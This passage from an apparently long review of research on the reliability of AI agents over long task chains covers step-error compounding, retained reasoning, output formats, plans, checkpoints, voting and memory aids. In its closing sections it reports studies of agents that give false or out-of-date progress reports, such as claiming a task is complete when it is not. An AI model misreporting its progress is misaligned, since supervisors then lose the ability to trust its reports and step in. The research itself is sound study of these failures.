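The 64 rounds take 192 calls, and setup and finishing take two each, for a total of 196. The final checksum must match exactly. Since the tools do the arithmetic, only the bookkeeping can go wrong. The most common new error was in the fourth step.

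The model was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Two companies, Fireworks and Groq, ran it on their servers.

| Provider | Runs | Runs that produced a checksum | Correct checksums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 105 | 34 | 21 |
| Groq | 73 | 2 | 0 |

The paper's main success rate for Fireworks is 62%, or 21 of 34 runs. The paper excludes 71 runs on each provider that never produced a checksum. Some of these were aborted development runs, but in others the model looped or stopped early, which a user would count as failure. If every excluded Fireworks run was a real failure, the success rate was 20%. If the error rate per step is constant, a 20% success rate over 196 steps corresponds to 99.2% accuracy per step, and 62% corresponds to 99.8%.

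However, the errors were not evenly spread. In seven long runs, the model jumped from round 39 to round 48, and none of those runs succeeded. Groq's results also show how much the provider can matter, even when the model's weights are the same. Providers can differ in numerical precision and in how they pass earlier text back to the model, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

### Removing or moving the reasoning

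gpt-oss-120b writes its reasoning in a separate channel from its visible messages. In the successful runs, the harness returned this reasoning to the model on every turn. When the harness removed it, success collapsed, although the model, prompt and input were the same. Putting exactly the same text in the visible message didn't help. These runs usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls, either by looping or by ending too soon.

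The paper concludes that the reasoning channel serves as the model's working memory. Alternatively, text in an unfamiliar place may have disrupted the model's behaviour. The paper gives no run counts for either change, so the size of the effect is unknown. Some providers reject requests that contain earlier reasoning, so developers using them can't return it through the proper channel.

This may not contradict Mouseli and Moayedi, whose agent did well in short runs without its earlier reasoning. Their runs had at most 16 turns, and keeping the reasoning had already begun to help at that length. The models also differ. Qwen3's standard chat format removes earlier reasoning, so Qwen3-8B was working under its usual conditions. Whether a harness can safely discard reasoning probably depends on both the model and the length of the chain.

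### Voting on the arithmetic

In the hardest version of the MD5 experiment, a second copy of gpt-oss-120b replaced the tools. It did each operation three times, each time with a fresh context, and the harness returned the majority answer. If the three attempts didn't produce a majority, the harness requested more.

Voting works well for short operations whose errors are independent. If a single attempt is right 99% of the time, at least two of three attempts will be right 99.97% of the time, which raises the chance of getting all 196 operations right from 14% to 94%. The paper reports high accuracy on individual operations but gives no success rate for complete runs without exact tools.

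The vote covered only the arithmetic, so it could not fix runs in which the first model had already mixed up the four numbers. Using a program to correct every arithmetic result did not fix those runs either.

### What a required format costs

Agents often have to write in a form that software can read, such as JSON, which arranges information in labelled fields. The format can affect accuracy even when the requested information is the same. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) compared answers in free text with answers in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. Its reasoning tests used single questions in mathematics, science and logic instead of chains of actions.

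All six open-weight models lost accuracy when the prompt requested an output format, by an average of 0.9 to 6.6 percentage points. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano showed no average loss. Most of the loss came from the request itself, and software that blocks any token that would break the format added little.

The formatted answers were often shorter, by a median of 162 tokens. Correct answers were most likely to become wrong when the format made the reply much shorter or much longer. Some of the apparent loss of accuracy from formatting may therefore come from cutting the written working. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the loss by letting the model answer freely and then convert its answer in a second query. This improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in only two. Reasoning before a formatted answer also helped on most of these tests.

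Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that how much a required format hurts performance depends on how close the task is to the limit of the model's ability. Fan also varied how the model wrote out its work on hard mathematics problems. The JSON version had separate fields for the known values, the approach, the steps and checks on those steps. A prose version requested the same content without the fields, which helps separate the effect of the format from that of the longer instructions.

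Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 89% with ordinary step-by-step text, 81% with the detailed prose instructions and 53% with JSON. But 49% of its JSON replies hit the limit of 2,048 tokens. With a limit of 8,192, it scored 84% with JSON, so most of the loss came from cutting replies short. GPT-4o-mini's results are better evidence that a format can lower accuracy by itself. Its accuracy fell from 62% to 34%, although none of its replies hit the limit, and raising the limit hardly helped.

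The evidence that stronger models are unaffected is less reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did equally well with and without JSON in the main test. But when Fan later reran the detailed JSON condition, the model scored 60% and 63%, down from 93% in the earlier batch. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the provider's service, because the other conditions stayed stable. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 5 percentage points on competition mathematics, which could be due to chance.

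Fan's tests of GPT-4o-mini also show what happens when an interface leaves no room for working.

| Required output | Accuracy | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step text | 60% | 752 |
| JSON with no set fields | 51% | 436 |
| JSON with detailed fields | 34% | 852 |
| A tool call | 10% | 328 |

When the model had to make a tool call, it wrote only the values for the call, without reasoning first. When it could choose whether to use the tool, it usually answered in text and scored 57%. The detailed JSON replies were the longest but still scored badly, so the amount of text can't fully explain the differences in score.

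A forced call is riskier when the agent has to calculate the value it sends than when it only has to copy an order number. Even a small loss of accuracy would matter in a long chain. If a format lowered step accuracy from 99% to 98.5%, the 50% horizon would fall from 69 steps to 46. Neither study measured the effect over a chain of steps, because both used single questions.

### Building an answer one piece at a time

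Splitting an answer into many small outputs is different from writing down intermediate results. *Correct Choices, Failed Sequences* (Lai, Yue and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a test called Choice2Seq, in which models had to multiply numbers or find the noun that matched a definition. They either chose a complete answer from eight candidates or built the answer one character at a time, with a new query for each character. Every query included the problem, the candidates and the characters chosen so far.

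| Model | Task | Chose the right answer | Also built it correctly, when the choice was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Multiplication | 97% | 33% |
| Jev | Nouns | 99% | 2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Multiplication | 98% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Nouns | 99% | 35% |

Jev, made by TypeSafe AI, can only choose among options, so building a word this way is an unusual use for it. Qwen3.5-27B, which can write normally, was tested on a subset of 96 problems of each kind. It got 94 products and 91 nouns right when it wrote the whole answer in one response, but only 14 products and 27 nouns when it received a separate query for each character.

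A likely reason is that the model never wrote down the full answer before spelling it out. To supply the fourth digit of a product, it had to work out the product again and find the right position in it. The two conditions also differed in other ways, so this explanation isn't certain.

In other tests, Lai and colleagues gave Jev its chosen nouns as plain text, and it copied 4 of 30 correctly. When they added a table listing the character at each position, it copied 29 correctly. Jev also copied wrong answers accurately, so the table improved the copying without correcting the original mistakes.

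Filling in one field at a time doesn't always cause trouble. In a test on customer dialogues, models had to record what the customer wanted. Jev got every field right in 429 turns when it filled in all the fields together, and in 420 of those same turns when it filled them in separately. Qwen was less accurate when it filled them in separately.

### Shorter and longer tool responses

A developer can also change what the agent reads. *AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varied the length of tool responses in records of a guessing game. A program generated the records and the models answered questions about them, so the test varied the models' input, not their writing.

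In the game, a player searches for a hidden item by asking about its attributes. The concise tool returned only the items that matched all the requested attributes. The verbose tool returned a full list for each attribute and left the model to compare them. The researchers kept the total text length similar, so records with concise responses had many more turns, sometimes hundreds.

Concise responses tended to help when the answer was in the tool's output, because the model had less text to search in each response. Verbose responses often helped with questions about the game's feedback, because the same amount of text covered fewer turns. This advantage of verbose responses may not apply to a task with a fixed number of lookups, where shorter responses would not add turns. For example, if the delivery firm's tool returned only the shipment number instead of the whole order, the agent would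 still need to open the same eight records.

Shortening the history can also make reliability fall faster as tasks get longer. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) compared a full history with a shorter one that carried the current state forward. Nine models followed sequences of 2 to 32 operations, such as updates to account balances or edits to a piece of text. Each time the sequence doubled, the odds of success fell by about 36% with the full history and 50% with the shortened one.

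A smaller window helped in the dictionary task, where the model needs only the latest total. Some of Mittal's tasks require several values, and Mittal suggests that shortening the history also removes earlier reasoning the model could have used.

### Reporting style and chain length

A brief search found no experiment that varies both reporting style and chain length in agents that use tools. Such an experiment would run chains of several lengths and compare three reporting styles: giving only a final answer, writing one line after each lookup, and restating the results in full after each lookup.

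Sinha and colleagues come close to testing how often a model should report. They kept the number of words in the dictionary task fixed and varied how many the model received per turn, so a model that received fewer words per turn had to state its total more often. Qwen3-32B did worse when it stated totals very frequently, while Gemma3-12B did best with either very few or very many words per turn. No reporting frequency was best for both models. The models had no tools, and the content of the report was always the same.

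An experiment on reporting style would also need to control hidden reasoning. An agent told to give only its final answer might still write every subtotal in its reasoning, so the lack of visible notes would be weak evidence about whether writing helps. The task also matters. In the eight-record lookup, every tool call already contains the latest identifier, so a separate line would mostly repeat it, but in the invoice task the calls don't contain the new subtotal, so writing it down adds information.

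When the agent needs to keep every result, restating them all after each lookup makes the output much longer. Over 100 lookups, writing one line per lookup produces 100 entries, while repeating every result found so far produces 5,050, and the agent could copy a value wrongly each time it repeats one. For a running total, the full state is just one number, so both styles would produce about the same amount of text.

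## Plans, checkpoints and summaries

A working record contains results the agent already has. The delivery firm's agent could also write a plan before opening the first record, stop halfway for a check, or replace the records it has read with a short summary. These methods change the failure curve in different ways.

A plan helps when the agent might choose the wrong next step, but it doesn't prevent errors in carrying out a step, such as miscopying a shipment number. Checking the work at a checkpoint doesn't change step accuracy, but if the check catches an error, the agent only has to redo the work since the last checkpoint instead of the whole run. A summary shortens the context, which can slow the decline in step accuracy during a run, but it may also drop or garble a value that the agent needs later.

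The value of summaries therefore depends on how often they go wrong. Suppose an agent has a step accuracy of 99% on a 100-step task, and summarising its context after every ten steps would raise this to 99.5%. With nine perfect summaries, its chance of completing the task would rise from 37% to 61%. If each summary had a 2% chance of losing something essential, the chance of completing the task would be about 51%. At 5%, it would be 38%, only slightly higher than without summaries.

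### A check after every ten steps

Suppose the harness splits the same 100 steps into ten segments and checks the result of each. If a segment fails, the agent returns to the last saved state and retries the segment once, and the harness keeps the second attempt.

Suppose a 100-step task is divided into ten equal segments, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and each segment is checked and retried once if found faulty. A segment succeeds on the first attempt with probability 0.99^10, or 90.4%, and fails with probability 9.6%. If the check is perfect, a segment stays wrong only if both attempts fail, which happens 0.9% of the time, so the whole task succeeds about 91% of the time. If the check catches only 80% of faulty segments, each segment ends up correct with probability 0.904 + 0.096 × 0.8 × 0.904, or 97.4%, and the whole task succeeds 76% of the time.

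| Arrangement | Task success | Average steps carried out |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 37% | 100 |
| One perfect check at the end, then one retry of the whole task | 60% | 163 |
| Perfect check after every ten steps, one retry each | 91% | 110 |
| Same, but the check catches 80% of faulty segments | 76% | 108 |
| Same, and the check also rejects 10% of correct segments | 70% | 117 |

Checking early uses fewer steps and is more effective than checking at the end, because a retry repeats only ten steps. The calculation assumes no false alarms, except in the last row. It also assumes that the agent can return to a saved state and that errors are independent, even between two attempts at the same segment.

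The least safe assumption is that retries are independent of earlier attempts. Agents often fail the same task every time, and may also fail the same segment every time. If retries could never remove the cause of a faulty segment, success would stay at 37% however good the check was.

In this model, splitting a task without checking each part doesn't raise the success rate. Khanal and colleagues recommend cutting long tasks into short ones and restarting the agent at each boundary. They estimate this could raise DeepSeek V3's success rate on their longest tasks from 80% towards the 93% it achieves on short ones. But every segment has to succeed, and five segments that each succeed 93% of the time all succeed only about 70% of the time. Any gain must therefore come from checks and retries, unless the segments are easier than the short tasks or a fresh context makes the agent more accurate.

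An agent checking its own work may catch far fewer than 80% of errors. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on agent failures. One of these papers describes a "verification gap" in ten leading agents, which could not reliably pick out the successful attempt when given several attempts at a task. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, reports that self-correction is unreliable without information from outside the model. The comparison of customer numbers in the delivery lookup uses such information.

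### Perfect help in three games

*LUMINA* (Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues, 2026) used three simple games to test how much planning or record-keeping could help an agent if it never went wrong. A program could work out the best moves at any point in these games, so it could give the agent perfect help.

- In ListWorld, the agent shortens a list by removing one item at a time, working from left to right. Each removal changes the positions of the items after it. To turn [4, 7, 1, 9] into [4, 9], the agent has to remove the item at position 1 twice, counting from zero. It can't undo a wrong removal.
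- In TreeWorld, the agent searches a branching structure for a certain value. It can ask only for the children of one node at a time, so it has to remember which branches it hasn't explored.
- In GridWorld, the agent moves across a square grid to a target and tries to avoid holes. It can see the whole grid, but must arrive within a cost limit.

The agents could receive three kinds of help. Planning help described one good next action. State help described the agent's current situation, such as the present list or position. The third kind removed the earlier history and left only the state description, so it was available only with state help. This made six combinations, including no help.

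Most of the tests used Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models wrote a short chain of reasoning before each action, but the researchers turned off the built-in thinking mode because token limits lowered performance when it was on in early trials.

Success fell sharply as the games got longer, while step accuracy (the share of actions that were among the best available from the agent's current situation) stayed much higher. Step accuracy was above 60% even in some settings where almost no run succeeded. A gap this large is expected when errors are irreversible, because the probabilities of getting each step right multiply. At 60% per step, only 0.6% of ten-step runs would succeed. The gap was especially large in ListWorld, where one wrong removal ends any chance of success.

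Rakhsha and colleagues gave larger models longer games to compare models of different sizes fairly. They chose lengths at which the models had similar success rates without help, about 30% in ListWorld and TreeWorld and 75% in GridWorld. The table shows how each kind of help changed the success rate, averaged over the games.

| Model size | Perfect planning | Perfect state | History removed |
|---|---|---|---|
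| 4 and 8 billion parameters | Helped | Tended to help less than in larger models | Helped |
| 14 and 32 billion parameters | Helped about as much as in smaller models | Tended to help more | Hurt |

The game mattered as much as the size of the model. Removing the history helped most in ListWorld, where old versions of the list distract the agent. The state description helped most in TreeWorld, probably because the agent has to backtrack. The description made little difference in GridWorld, where planning helped and removing the history made performance worse.

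The harm to larger models may also depend on the game. In ListWorld, Qwen3 models of every size did better without the history, so their average loss probably came from the other two games. But GPT-4o, a much larger model, showed signs of doing worse in ListWorld without it.

These results come from small games and mostly from one family of models, and the help the models received was always correct. An agent that writes its own plan or state description can get it wrong, so its gains would probably be smaller.

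### Adding and removing a plan

Coding agents often work from a plan that the harness's designers wrote into the prompt. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) changed this plan in SWE-agent, a harness for fixing reported bugs in real software projects. The standard plan has four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, change the code, and test the change. The study covers 21,120 runs with four models, mostly on 497 problems from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark.

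All four models solved fewer problems without the plan. The drop was small for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, because they followed much the same procedure without instructions. It was larger for DeepSeek-V3 and especially DeepSeek-R1, which often went straight from finding the code to changing it and skipped the tests. R1 benefited from the plan even though it followed it less closely than the other models did, so a plan can help an agent that doesn't carry out all of it.

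An incomplete plan could be worse than none. When the plan left out only the reproduction test, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small wrote such tests less often than with no plan, and their success rates fell. The omission seems to have acted as an instruction not to write them. When the plan lacked the reproduction phase, DeepSeek-R1 wrote its tool calls as plain text in 349 cases, and the harness could not run them. Adding a harmless final phase, a summary of the changes, caused the same failure in 413 cases. Much of R1's loss in performance under altered plans may therefore reflect sensitivity to the prompt rather than a need for any particular phase.

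Each model also failed 11 to 34 problems with the standard plan that it solved without the plan, although only 4 to 16 of these differences persisted across repeated runs. In the cases that Liu and colleagues inspected, the agent followed the plan and wrote a test meant to reproduce the bug, but the test was faulty and the agent kept changing the code to satisfy it. Without the plan, the agent skipped the test and fixed the bug.

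Repeating the standard plan every five steps raised success for all four models. This fits the idea that a plan loses influence as the context fills up, but the reminder may also have helped simply by interrupting unproductive work. Liu and colleagues did not test a reminder with different content.

A few other studies tested plans that were more specific to the task. In *Aligning Progress and Feasibility* (2026), adding a blueprint that divided the task into stages raised success to 92% and shortened the average run from 21.6 actions to 16.4. In a separate test, removing the memory that tracked progress through these stages lowered success by 4.5 percentage points. Most of the agent's actions were still valid, but it took about 20 actions instead of 15.

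*Bridging Thought and Action* (2026) compared four versions of a robot-control agent in simulation. One had only a basic prompt, one made a temporary plan, one kept a written plan, and one also tied every tool call to that plan. Keeping the plan and enforcing it both contributed to success, and the gains were largest for open-weight models on long navigation tasks. Enforcement suits a route with known stages but would be riskier for the delivery lookup, where a split order could make the plan wrong.

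### Whether agents follow their plans

Outside controlled tests, agents often depart from their stated plans. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. In 2,646 of these sessions, a stated plan could be compared with the harness's log of tool calls. On average, the agents left 27.7% of the planned steps undone.

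The researchers also measured whether agents kept to the planned order. They sorted planned and actual steps into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands. They then found the longest series of planned steps that also appeared in the log in the same order:

divergence = 1 − (length of that series) / (number of planned steps)

If an agent plans to read a file, edit it, run the tests and fetch a web page, but does only the first three, in that order, its divergence is 0.25. The average divergence was 0.36.

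Both figures are rough. A planned step counts as done if the agent took any action of the same type, so a plan to read one file counts as carried out if the agent read a different one. Sessions had a median of 59 actions and there were only six types, so this method misses many departures from the plan. Other errors may have inflated the figures. A language model extracted the planned steps from the agents' text, and a hand check of a sample found that about a fifth of the sampled steps were not stated there as intentions. These steps could be counted as abandoned even though the agent never planned them.

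Divergence from the plan had no apparent link to whether the developer later changed or removed the agent's code (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.35), though the interval does not rule out a moderate effect in either direction. Later changes are also an imperfect measure of failure, because developers change working code for many reasons and may miss code that is wrong. Still, the result gives no reason to treat a departure from the plan as a sign of failure. An agent writes its plan before it has seen most of the files, so dropping a step may be the right response to what it finds.

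Sessions often contained more than one plan. When an agent wrote both a to-do list and a plan in ordinary text, the two agreed only weakly. The list usually came early and followed the user's request, while the later text described the next few operations in the code. A supervisor could reach different conclusions about whether the agent is on track depending on which plan they compare with the run.

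### Why results on memory aids conflict

Khanal and colleagues, whose 23,392 runs showed success falling as tasks got longer, also tested a harness that gave the agent a notebook. The agent could save notes with a tool, and the harness inserted all the saved notes into the prompt on every turn. On tasks that take a person more than 30 minutes, the notebook helped none of the ten models. Kimi K2.5's partial-credit score fell from 0.85 to 0.71 and Mistral 24B's from 0.71 to 0.58. Most of the other changes were small.

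Khanal and colleagues attribute the losses to overhead. Saving a note takes a step, and a growing notebook takes up more of the prompt on each turn. This explanation fits an earlier analysis of shorter tasks, in which two Llama models gained slightly from the notebook. Note-taking may also have pushed some runs over the harness's limits on steps and input tokens. A test with higher limits would show how much of the harm comes from the notes themselves.

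Yi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks*, report large gains from a different method, in which a small separate model edits the agent's context before each step. The model can delete, rewrite or merge any earlier messages. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it mainly when the agent reached the right answer, and left the agent unchanged. They tested the method on 150 difficult search questions, with four agents and three runs per question.

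| Who manages the context | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nobody; the full history stays | 24.2% |
| The agent summarises after every step | 22.1% |
| The agent can call a tool to prune its history | 25.7% |
| An untrained manager edits freely | 22.0% |
| A trained manager always summarises | 29.4% |
| A trained manager edits freely | 33.6% |

Results differed widely between agents, which the averages don't show. Kimi-K2's accuracy rose from 19% to 30% when it summarised its own history, but GLM-4.5-Air's fell from 33% to 12%. The trained managers kept about 7,000 tokens of context for GLM, which did best without help, and about 1,900 for DeepSeek-V3, which did worst. Similarly, in *LUMINA*, removing the history helped smaller models and hurt larger ones.

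The trained manager often kept a short list of the question's requirements, current leads, rejected answers and searches that had found nothing. The list was especially useful for Kimi-K2, which had repeated itself in 43% of its tool calls. With the manager, its accuracy rose to 36%.

Both studies used versions of Kimi and DeepSeek, so the choice of model alone is unlikely to explain their conflicting results. Khanal's notebook left the history in place and added text to it, while Yi's manager replaced much of the history. Khanal's long tasks also left less room for improvement, since Kimi K2.5 already scored 0.85 on them. Kimi-K2 answered fewer than a fifth of Yi's search questions, where long search results quickly fill the context.

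The comparison with an unaided agent also favours Yi's method, because the manager trained on 680 questions of the same kind as the test questions, with extra rewards when the agent's searches found useful documents. It may therefore have learned how to search as well as what to keep. But managers trained with one agent usually helped other agents too, improving accuracy in 23 of 28 pairings, so they had learned more than the habits of the agent they trained with.

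Another apparent success for memory and reflection came mostly from checking whether proposed actions were possible. In *Cognitive Extensions for Dual-Process Language Agents*, dos Santos and Oliveira (2026) added two modules to an agent that carries out simple science experiments in a text-based world. A memory module retrieved records of earlier attempts. A self-reflection module compared each proposed action with the list of actions currently possible, and called a critic if the agent got stuck.

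| Version | Success rate | Score on the longest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Neither module | 24% | 50.9 |
| Memory | 27% | 47.8 |
| Self-reflection | 41% | 61.6 |
| Both | 43% | 61.7 |

Memory alone lowered the score on the longest tasks, as the notebook did in Khanal's study. The self-reflection module rejected about 20 proposed actions per run but called the critic only once or twice, so most of its benefit probably came from the list of possible actions, which the game supplied. When the researchers raised the limit on critic calls from three to six, the average score over all tasks fell from 64 to 53. The module's benefit is evidence for checks against outside information that take little compute, but it gives little support for the claim that more reflection makes an agent more reliable.

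Keeping too few screenshots can hurt an agent's performance as much as keeping too many. In *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026), an agent's score on 93 tasks that each involved several programs fell by 6.6 percentage points when it kept only the latest screenshot, and by 5.5 points when it kept every screenshot. On a different set of tasks, removing the agent's check after each action lowered its score by 2 points out of 49, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

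### A million steps with voting

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) took small steps and frequent checks much further in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, which applied them to the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 (2^20 − 1) moves. In earlier tests, leading models could rarely solve the puzzle with more than five or six disks, which take at least 31 and 63 moves.

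Their system, MAKER, makes a separate query for every move. Each query gives the model only the information needed for that move, and the model returns the move and the resulting position of the disks. The system collects answers until one has k more votes than any other, then passes the winning position to the next query. It also discards answers with warning signs such as a broken format, because a model that gets the format wrong may also have reasoned badly.

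The vote takes the place of a check. Suppose each answer is right with probability p, and in the worst case all wrong answers are identical. The chance that the right answer wins the vote is:

P(correct) = p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

If k is 1, this is just p. If p is 99% and k is 3, the chance of a wrong result is about one in a million. Raising P(correct) to the power of the number of moves gives the chance of solving the whole puzzle:

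| Accuracy of one answer | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| 99% | 34% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

Each extra vote in the required lead cuts the error rate by a constant factor, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. With a required lead of three votes (k = 3), MAKER completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error, using a relatively small model with no built-in reasoning. However, voting requires many queries. At 99% accuracy, reaching a lead of three takes slightly more than three answers per move, or about 3.2 million in total.

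The formula requires p to be above 50%. More generally, the right answer has to be more likely than any single wrong one, because otherwise a longer vote makes a wrong result more likely. The answers also have to be independent. If something in a position misleads the model every time, every vote will go to the same wrong answer. Discarding suspicious answers is meant to reduce shared errors, but it can't rule them out.

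The puzzle meets several other conditions that most work does not. The steps are known in advance, and the position of the disks contains all the information needed for the next query. The program can compare answers exactly, and collecting votes changes nothing in the outside world. MAKER's vote also covers the state it passes on, which is possible because that state is short and has one correct form. The vote in the MD5 experiment covered only the arithmetic.

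Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program can solve the puzzle, and present the puzzle as a test of error correction. Parts of real work are similar. For example, the delivery firm could take a vote on which shipment number appears in order 5520, since each answer is short and easy to compare. Voting would be harder to apply to Sánchez's document questions, where several routes may be reasonable.

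## What an agent's progress reports get right and leave out

MAKER's program counted the moves, so it could always calculate how much of the puzzle was left. Most harnesses have no such count, so they and their users depend on the agent to report its progress. A progress report has to be true when somebody reads it and contain what that reader needs, unlike notes for the model's own use or a plan that the agent may abandon. A short status label can be checked for truth, but a longer report also has to be checked for omissions.

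### Stage tags in customer-service tasks

Many harnesses use the model's output to decide whether a run should continue. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang and colleagues examined 17 widely used agent frameworks and found that 13 work this way. A run can end too soon if the model wrongly signals that it is done. In one task, a customer's connection had to reach at least 200 megabits per second. It measured 27.5, but the model signalled that it was done and the harness ended the run.

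To measure such errors, the researchers added a reporting rule to τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench in which an agent helps a simulated customer. The agent had to end every message to the customer with one of the four stage tags described earlier. For each message, a program replayed the conversation up to that point in a fresh copy of the environment and determined the correct stage before looking at the tag. The environment's state is the same whether an agent is still gathering information or is ready to act, so the program accepted either tag until the state had changed. This makes the early stage the easiest to report correctly.

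Eleven models attempted all the telecom tasks. Four included the tag in at most about 10% of their messages, and the other seven included it in at least 93%. The table shows how often five of those seven reported the right stage. "Mid-task" means the agent had changed something but had not finished the task.

| Model | Before acting | Mid-task | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 6% | 89% |
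| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 12% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96% | 42% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Nearly 100% | 100% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99% | 74% | 64% |

The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra depend on a correction, because these models put some or all of their messages inside a JSON wrapper that the original scoring program could not parse. Without the correction, GPT-6 Astra scores 0% at every stage. A harness with an equally strict parser would have received no usable reports from it, even though the tags inside the wrapper were usually right until the task was complete.

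Most of the wrong mid-task tags were out of date. Among the five models that did worst at this stage, 82% to 90% of the readable wrong tags named a stage from before the agent had acted, and the rest marked the task complete too early. An out-of-date tag wouldn't make a harness stop the run, but it could mislead a supervisor who wants to step in before the agent changes a customer's account.

Accuracy also fell during the mid-task stage. Between the first and last fifths of this stage, it dropped from 31% to 5% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 22% to 7% for GPT-5.5. Self-conditioning could explain the drop, since each wrong tag stays in the context, but so could the growing length of the context. Wang and colleagues did not rewrite the history to separate the two causes.

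GPT-6 Astra had the opposite problem. After a task was complete, it reported completion in only 65 of 135 messages, and its wrong tags all named an earlier stage. In 18 of the 135 cases, it had correctly transferred the customer to a human. In another 42, the fault was fixed but the customer had not yet confirmed it. GPT-6 Astra never reported completion in these 60 cases, so it was right in 65 of the other 75, or 87%. This split is approximate because a simple keyword search identified the confirmations. GPT-6 Astra may have taken "completed" to mean that the customer's problem was solved and confirmed, while the scoring program checked only the system and the required actions. Waiting for the customer to confirm is a reasonable standard, and clearer instructions might remove much of this error.

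Correct reports and successful work don't always go together. In one run, GPT-5.5 completed the task even though it reported in both mid-task tags that it had not yet changed anything.

### Four ways to fail to report

Real conversations reach some stages more often than others, so Wang and colleagues also built a scripted test called StageIF. It has 12 scenarios about scheduling or customer support. The model writes the next reply at five points in each scenario. It should give a report at four of them and call a tool without reporting at the other. The earlier replies are scripted, so a mistake at one point can't affect the next.

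In one example, the user wants to move a meeting and notify the participants. The meeting has been moved, and a report is now due. StageIF classifies the possible replies as follows:

| Model's reply | Result |
|---|---|
| A message that the participants are next, with the tag for unfinished work | Correct |
| The same message without a tag | Omitted report |
| A call to the notification tool | Tool call in place of a report |
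| The message with a broken tag | Malformed report |
| The message with the tag for a completed task | Wrong stage |

Six of the seven models in the main test reported more accurately once the task was finished, by 29 to 89 percentage points over their average at three earlier moments. Qwen3.5-35B, for example, was right 98% of the time at the end, but 1% when it was ready to act and 3% after the first of two actions. GPT-5.5 showed no clear difference.

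Most failures were omitted reports and tool calls. Wrong stages appeared in at most about 14% of replies at any point, but on τ²-bench they were the main problem for the models that did worst mid-task. The same model can therefore fail differently in different settings.

Counting a tool call as a failed report is debatable. The prompt required a tag on written replies to tool results and forbade one on tool calls. It also required the model to ask the user before doing anything consequential. A model that went straight to the next call therefore skipped a confirmation but didn't break the rule about tags. Two of nine models went straight to the next call at nearly half of the intermediate points even when the prompt didn't mention tags. Asking for tags made both do so more often, but made no clear difference to six of the other seven.

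Giving the models the true stage hardly improved their reports, so a lack of that information can't be the main cause of the reports' flaws. A reminder at the end of the prompt reduced omissions from 25% to 17% at the two points where the model could act. Tool calls stayed at about half of all replies.

When a report was missing and the models were asked a separate question, they named the correct stage in 98% of 2,654 cases. This was an easy test, because the correct answer was the same every time. Asking again did not correct false reports. In 820 cases where a model had wrongly reported that the task was complete, it gave the same answer the second time. A harness can therefore ask for a missing report, but it needs outside evidence to check whether a report is true.

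Some false reports may come from an ambiguity in the word "completed". When Wang and colleagues removed the tool for the remaining step and told the models that another system would handle that step, false reports of completion rose from 6% to 64%. The models may have meant that they had nothing left to do, although the user's task was still unfinished.

### Reporting at the end or throughout

The researchers also compared three kinds of report in the same scripted conversations, using nine models: a marker the model had to add only to its final reply, the machine-readable stage tag, and an ordinary sentence stating whether the task was still in progress.

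| Required report | Correct whenever due | Correct at the final point |
|---|---|---|
| Marker in the final reply only | 99% | 99% |
| Stage tag for a program | 57% | 98% |
| Status sentence | 44% | 100% |

The models' difficulty came from reporting during the work. When the task was finished, the marker, the tag and the sentence were all almost always correct. The middle column makes models look far better at reporting in a final reply because the marker was due only then, while the tag and the sentence were also due earlier. The figure for the status sentence counts any reply that contains the right sentence, and requiring the exact form lowers it to 29%.

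Reporting requirements might also affect the work itself. Eight models attempted 12 two-step tasks, six times each, with two harness configurations. In one, the model had to put a stage tag on its messages, and the harness ended the run if a tag was missing or marked the task as complete. The other had no tags and ended the run when the model made no tool call. Models completed 40.8% of tasks with the tags and 53.8% without them, a difference of 13 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 19).

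This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reporting, because the instructions and the rule for ending a run changed together. With tags, 23% of runs ended because a tag was missing and 2% because the model claimed completion too soon. Some of the runs with a missing tag might have succeeded if the harness had ignored the omission. One model's completion rate was 68 percentage points lower with the tags, while another's was 25 points higher. Two models accounted for 110 of the 131 runs that ended because of a missing tag. A fairer test would use the same stopping rule in both configurations and require tags in only one.

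Wang and colleagues also tried a harness that checked the task's state directly and told the model to continue if work remained. Success was 41% with one version of this message and 81% with one that also let the model fill in missing details with default values. Adding this permission made about three times as much difference as removing the tags. Small differences in instructions can outweigh the effect of a reporting rule, so a test of reporting has to keep the other instructions the same.

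### Asking for a percentage

A progress report can also affect the agent's next action if it stays in the context. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this in WebShop, the simulated online shop. Before each action, the model estimated how much of the task it had completed and gave its reasons. The researchers added this estimate to the prompt for the next action.

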